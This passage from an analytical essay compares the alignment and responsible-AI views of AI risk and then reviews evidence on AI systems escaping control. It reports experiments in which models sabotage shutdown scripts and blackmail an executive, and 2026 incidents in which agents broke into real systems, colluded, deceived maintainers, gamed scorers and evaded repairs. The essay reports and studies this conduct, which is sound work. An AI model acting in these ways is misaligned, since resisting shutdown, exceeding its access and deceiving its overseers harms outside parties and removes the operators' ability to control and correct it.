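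| 2. Responsibility cannot pass to a machine | Does calling a system an agent lead people to excuse its makers? | Who should pay when nobody was careless? | Is the system an agent? |
| 3. Superintelligence is speculative and a distraction | How capable will systems become? Will they resist correction? Will warning come in time? | Do people already harmed come first? Who bears the burden of proof? | What counts as superintelligence? |
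| 4. Alignment treats a question of values as technical | Whose values does preference training leave out? | Whose values should a system follow? | What does "aligned" mean? |

The factual part of claim 1 is about how much anyone can do. Bristow and colleagues consider social problems much harder to solve than technical ones, so they find it odd that AI ethicists believe developers can do something about the social problems while alignment researchers doubt that developers can solve even the technical ones. Experience with new laws could narrow this disagreement, but it would not answer Dignum's complaint that a very small group decides for everybody. Even if everyone knew that a few companies were going to safely build a superintelligence that would cure most diseases, she could still object that nobody had asked the public, and so could an alignment researcher.

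Claim 2 is the most conceptual. Whether a system makes plans that extend over years is a factual question, but whether that makes it an agent depends on the definition. If Dignum and Häggström both gave a system a 5 per cent chance of disabling its off switch, they could take the same precautions without agreeing on whether to call it an agent. Dignum cares about the word because she thinks it lets companies escape blame. Researchers could test that by describing the same accident with and without calling the system an agent, then asking people who was at fault.

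Claim 3 is mostly factual. Bristow and colleagues consider the likelihood of uncontrollable agents one of the root differences between the camps. As they describe it, alignment researchers think developers will eventually be able to build such agents, while AI ethicists think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Both could be right if developers become able to build them only after the foreseeable future.

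They could agree on the date and still disagree about how much warning people will get. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say we will know in advance if the danger is becoming credible, because an AI system would need things like a fully automated economy before it could survive without us. Nielsen grants that people usually fix the problems of a new technology as they appear, but he doubts that institutions will always have time. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

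The burden of proof is harder to classify. Cohen and his co-authors want governments to prohibit some agents until someone can show they are safe, while Richards and colleagues want to see warning signs before governments make extinction a global priority. Part of this is a disagreement about how much warning to expect. But people who agree on the odds can also disagree about which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *M* the cost of ignoring a real danger, and *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is better when

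p · M > (1 − p) · F

Someone who thinks acting on a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a real danger should act when *p*, the probability that the danger is real, is above 50 per cent. Someone who thinks ignoring a real danger is ten times worse should act when *p* is above about 9 per cent. If both put *p* at 20 per cent, only the second should act, even though they agree on the facts.

Almost no amount of evidence would refute claim 4, because a developer who knew exactly what every user in every country wanted from a model would still have to decide whose wishes should prevail when they conflict.

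### A calculation with eight billion people

Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within a decade. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

If the chance that everyone dies is 0.001 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 80,000. This is an average, since either everyone would die or nobody would.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to rebuild a dangerous road junction. They put a money value on preventing each death and compare the total with the cost of the work. Suppose a government values each life at $1 million, counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, and is considering a programme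 that would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. If the risk is 1 per cent, the programme is worth $8 trillion. If the risk is 0.001 per cent, it is worth $8 billion. A programme costing $100 billion would therefore be worth far more than its cost in the first case and far less in the second.

Longtermism makes the most difference when the probability of extinction is low. A 0.001 per cent chance of extinction has an expected loss of 80,000 lives if only people alive today are counted, and about 10 million if a trillion future people are included. A longtermist can therefore accept a sceptic's forecast and still put extinction first, so their disagreement is about values. But Shulman and Thornley warn that one prominent longtermist argument "overshoots", because it implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. They conclude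 that democratic governments cannot base their policy on that argument.

Another question of values is how much priority to give people who are already badly off. Bristow and colleagues describe the values of alignment research as mainly utilitarian, which means protecting the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations. They describe those of AI ethics as egalitarian or prioritarian. A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for the worst-off.

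To see when this matters, suppose a government can afford either the programme that removes a tenth of the extinction risk or better care that would save 20,000 of its poorest patients. The table shows which choice does more good, first if those patients' lives count the same as anyone else's and then if they count ten times as much.

| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved by the programme | Equal weight | Tenfold weight for the patients |
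|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000,000 | Programme | Programme |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | Programme | Patients |
| 0.001% | 8,000 | Patients | Patients |

Utilitarians and prioritarians, who care far more about the worst-off, disagree only in the middle row. Prioritarians favour the patients there, even though extinction would kill the world's poorest people too. If the poorest are a tenth of humanity and each counts tenfold, the programme's score in that row rises to 152,000, still below the patients' 200,000. At 1 per cent, both groups should want to prevent extinction, and at 0.001 per cent both should help the patients. Much of the apparent clash of values between the camps may therefore come from their different forecasts.

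### Why some critics reject the calculation

Richards and colleagues compare concern about extinction by AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Multiplying an infinite harm by any chance above zero gives an infinite result, so avoiding that harm overrides every other concern. They point out that societies don't set priorities this way. An asteroid could wipe us out, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing an impact.

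This is a good objection to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but 80 million expected deaths is a finite number. Richards and his co-authors also say that people should consider probabilities as well as outcomes, and the calculation includes both. They mainly disagree with alignment researchers about the probability, which they think is very low.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call the practice "pseudo-quantification" because attaching a number to speculation makes it look like measurement. The wide range of estimates supports their objection. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It puts Hinton at about 50 per cent, although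 he has given a much lower figure elsewhere. The government's best choice in the example depended entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

But governments have to decide with or without a probability estimate, and a government that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must prioritise, and remark that they don't worry much about an alien invasion. That is reasonable because an invasion seems very unlikely, which is itself a rough judgement of probability. Their objection is a good reason to prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, but it doesn't show that the true probability is low.

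Loi and colleagues' objection that rights should not go into such a sum is different, because better estimates cannot answer it. Someone who believes that a hospital wrongs a patient by giving her less care because of her race might agree with every forecast in the calculation and still not accept that a small reduction in everyone's risk makes up for that wrong.

### What podcast guests disagree about

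Koçak and colleagues tried to measure how much of the disagreement about AI is about facts. They used language models to extract arguments about AI's risks from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, even if the speakers had never met, and looked for the premises on which the two conflicted. They called a conflict a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

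Claims about causes made up 40.1 per cent of the roots, forecasts 25.7 per cent, claims about present facts 19.0 per cent and values 11.1 per cent. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate what it will do, while pessimists see a process whose abilities and failures people cannot fully foresee.

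The study probably underestimates how much values matter to the responsible-AI critique, because it compares only arguments about the same topic. Two people arguing about extinction will rarely disagree about whether it is bad. Dignum's disagreement with alignment researchers is partly about whether to spend time on extinction or on other harms, and comparisons within a single topic leave that out.

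Values did come up when the guests discussed other topics. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would be widely shared and about what society owes the people who lose out if most others benefit.

The method has weaknesses too. Speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but the models could summarise each argument faithfully and still misidentify why two arguments conflict.

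### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a similar division among researchers. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and the 111 responses showed two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

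The clusters are less distinct than their names suggest. Overall, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that we can always turn AI systems off, and academics averaged 2.93. Their averages were much closer, at 3.71 and 3.35, on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, which should be a defining belief of the agent view. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so these averages appear to come from only seven people.

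Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of alignment research. According to his abstract, only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it at least fairly well and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Field also had participants read a short passage, which for some was a warning about advanced AI, and their opinions barely changed.

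Most people Field contacted had written machine-learning papers, and he didn't treat responsible-AI scholars as a separate group. But one respondent made the responsible-AI argument, writing that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". That person could believe AI is a controllable tool and still worry a great deal about who controls it.

### Eight weeks of argument

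If most of the dispute is factual, people should be able to make progress by arguing about the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes two groups of eleven. The concerned group was made up of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by people in the effective altruism community. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

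The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' median rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused their changes. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. Answering one of the best would probably close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The concerned participants' cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

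The concerned group and the sceptics agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought there was roughly a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

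The result is less surprising when compared with those of other adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34 per cent of participating scholars reported a clear change in anyone's beliefs.

People can also interpret new evidence in the same way and still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose both groups agree that some discovery is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, each group should multiply its odds by ten. The concerned group's estimate rises from 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) to about 71 per cent (10 to 4), while the sceptics' rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. The gap grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To bring the sceptics to 50 per cent, the discovery would have to be more than 800 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe.

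A theorem by Robert Aumann implies that rational people who start with the same probabilities cannot knowingly end up with different ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical starting probabilities problematic, and it did not hold in this study. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans.

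Richards and colleagues dispute that comparison, because less intelligent species have also wiped out more intelligent ones. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian, for example, probably helped cause a mass extinction of animals. This undermines the idea that intelligence decides which species survive, but it is hardly reassuring, because it suggests that species can cause extinctions without intending to.

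The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. The concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics expected real demonstrations to shift their views. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves without help and avoid being shut down. If several years passed without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less.

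## Evidence on whether AI systems escape their operators' control

The control argument depends on two claims, that AI systems sometimes act against their operators' wishes and that operators sometimes cannot stop them. Evidence for the first has grown since 2025, initially from experiments and then from real break-ins. There is much less evidence for the second. In the main incidents of 2026, either the agents had finished before anyone noticed or people shut them down.

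### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran the best-known test of shutdown resistance. A model worked through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could tamper with the script that would shut it down. In Palisade's 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown and in 7 of 100 with one. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish extended the test to more models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it. The highest rate in any condition was 97 per cent.

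These rates depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. So a survival drive probably doesn't explain the resistance, though the control argument doesn't depend on one.

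In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether models would harm people to avoid replacement. They gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. Each model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. In a variant, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was in a test.

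Summerfield and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), object to this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into a few impressive signs. They think researchers looking for scheming AI make similar mistakes by relying on anecdotes and contrived scenarios, often omitting a proper control condition, and describing a model's output as if it revealed human motives.

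This is a strong objection to treating the percentages as forecasts. The blackmail scenario gave the model a secret, a deadline and hardly any other way to avoid being replaced, so the 96 per cent rate is almost no guide to how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone. The objection is weaker against the claim that models can behave this way. To answer it properly, researchers would need cases in which nobody had set up the incentive to misbehave.

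### Deception in a routine test

A year later, Summerfield's own institute found such a case. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents practise hacking, and ran the hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026.

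In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

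AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no real-world harm. AISI published its own account of the incident in August and admitted several faults. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI adds that some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

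Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, about 21 per cent of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, about 3 per cent of its 35. AISI recorded nothing similar from the other five models. These figures are rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face was much larger. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation,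 carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. METR's investigators found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined partly because they tended to help their peers.

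Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as written, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They sought Hugging Face's files to learn how the scorer worked, not to take money or secrets for their own sake. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed with each other. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined showed interest in falsifying those records to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented.

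Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed a breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents, which were by then breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. The two companies connected the events on 20 July, and OpenAI began containing the agents that day. It announced its responsibility on 21 July. It reported that most of the research models had been shut down by 23 July, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

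OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff told them they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It took the service offline, applied fixes, and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. The company says that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

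METR's evidence is unusually detailed, but OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier training incidents, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they admit they couldn't rule out that it deceived them.

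### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

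Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, they did have access. The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 considered this but concluded, wrongly, that it was still in a simulation. A malicious software package it published ran on 15 real systems.
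- An unreleased research model decided that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic calls these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is fair for much of what happened, since an agent that believes it is in an exercise isn't defying anyone by attacking the targets. The description fits Opus 4.7 much less well, because in two runs the model rationalised that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it never stopped on the grounds that the company was real. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder description, although it says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It has been discussing an independent review with METR.

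### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did the least damage but went undisclosed the longest. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

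Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after searching old training and evaluation runs, but waited until 10 September to report it, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

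Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, represented the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, its chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents.

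The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that the government will set up a regulator and require companies to report such incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review's findings remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whom the reviewers considered at fault.

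Australian police have not opened an investigation because nobody formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also says the agent broke no current law, but the absence of a complaint doesn't establish that the breach was lawful. The government is considering an offence of failing to prevent such acts. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

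### How long it took people to find out

| Incident | Agents acted | Operator found out | Operator told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July |
| AISI's evaluation | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before publication in August |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

Accountability depends partly on detection, the condition that failed most clearly in these cases. Only AISI caught its agents while they were still acting against outsiders, and it did so through general security monitoring. Anthropic's review and OpenAI's search of its old runs both came after the attack on Hugging Face, so we might not know about the other break-ins if Hugging Face had been less alert.

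Attribution was slow but possible. Correction mostly worked too, since OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could all stop their tests once they knew of a problem. The incidents were serious lapses of control that lasted from days to months, but none was permanent. The most worrying evidence about correction is that agents got around OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July within three days.

### What alignment researchers see in the incidents

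Alignment researchers see the incidents as cases of agents exceeding their authority before any customer had used them. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. ExploitGym's instructions required the agents to use one particular flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. The agents worked very hard to get around that rule, so they hadn't simply misunderstood their instructions.

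OpenAI's training records support this reading. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that the model had increasingly probed parts of its environment that it wasn't supposed to touch. It received a reward when this helped it complete a task. The objective was misspecified, as it was for the hospital program, but this system also took steps to hide how it had got its results.

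The incidents fit the rest of the control argument less well. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR's investigators found that some volunteered for experiments likely to wreck their own runs because the results would help the others. This is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, though an agent that has already given up on its own task has little reason to protect its run. The agents also described their deceptions openly in their reasoning, which OpenAI could read afterwards. An AI preparing a treacherous turn would have to hide its plans much better. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

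Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. This is hard to believe of the whole series, because Hugging Face detected its intruder without knowing whose it was, and AISI does not sell models.

### What responsible-AI scholars can point to

Responsible-AI scholars can accept all these facts and still say that people caused the trouble. Someone set impossible tasks, left a connection open, or switched off the filters. OpenAI's staff chose not to stop a suspicious run on 27 June and chose to restart the tests on 7 July. OpenAI presumably knows who made these decisions, and different ones might well have prevented the attack.

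The OpenAI case also looks like a failure of the Delft philosophers' tracing condition, because the people who knew about the message board were not the people responsible for handling incidents. One team had seen the board in May, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered.

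OpenAI's experiments after the attack also support this reading. The company found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. If the set-up matters that much, the people who choose it have a great deal of control. However, the result comes from OpenAI itself, and even a small rate still matters. A hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into about seven, and each of the main discoveries in the attack began with a single agent.

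The two readings conflict less than their supporters may think. OpenAI was careless, and its agents did things it hadn't intended and took weeks to understand. The late disclosure to Australia was entirely a human failure, since no agent stopped OpenAI from writing to the government in August. But blaming the staff for 27 June doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack they had recognised as wrong. It is harder to say whether better-run tests would prevent such incidents or only make them rarer.

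### Evidence that would help to decide

The most useful experiment would repeat these evaluations with solvable tasks, explicit limits and no accidental internet access, run by investigators the developer didn't choose. If the unsanctioned acts almost disappeared, responsible-AI scholars would have good reason to attribute them to bad set-ups. If the acts persisted, as they did in some of AISI's properly specified runs, better management alone would seem inadequate. Incidents in ordinary commercial use, with every safeguard on, would also support the alignment researchers' interpretation.

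Neither of these would show that people can permanently lose control. The important evidence for that would be an agent that kept running after its operators had seriously tried to stop it, or that hid its plans from people who were reading its reasoning at the time. Several years of more capable agents without such a case would support the responsible-AI view that existing methods of control are enough if people use them.

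Investigators also need to see how companies make their decisions. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. Responsible-AI scholars would also want the internal messages, to learn who raised concerns and who overruled them. It is hard to judge risk from a count of incidents unless companies report how many runs they searched. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten were one in twelve, under very different conditions.

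Newer models may behave better. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its most recent model was the only one to stop, but acknowledges that one model stopping once is slight evidence. Even a long run of good results would be ambiguous if models learned to recognise tests. Claude Opus 4, for example, committed blackmail far less often when it said it was being tested.
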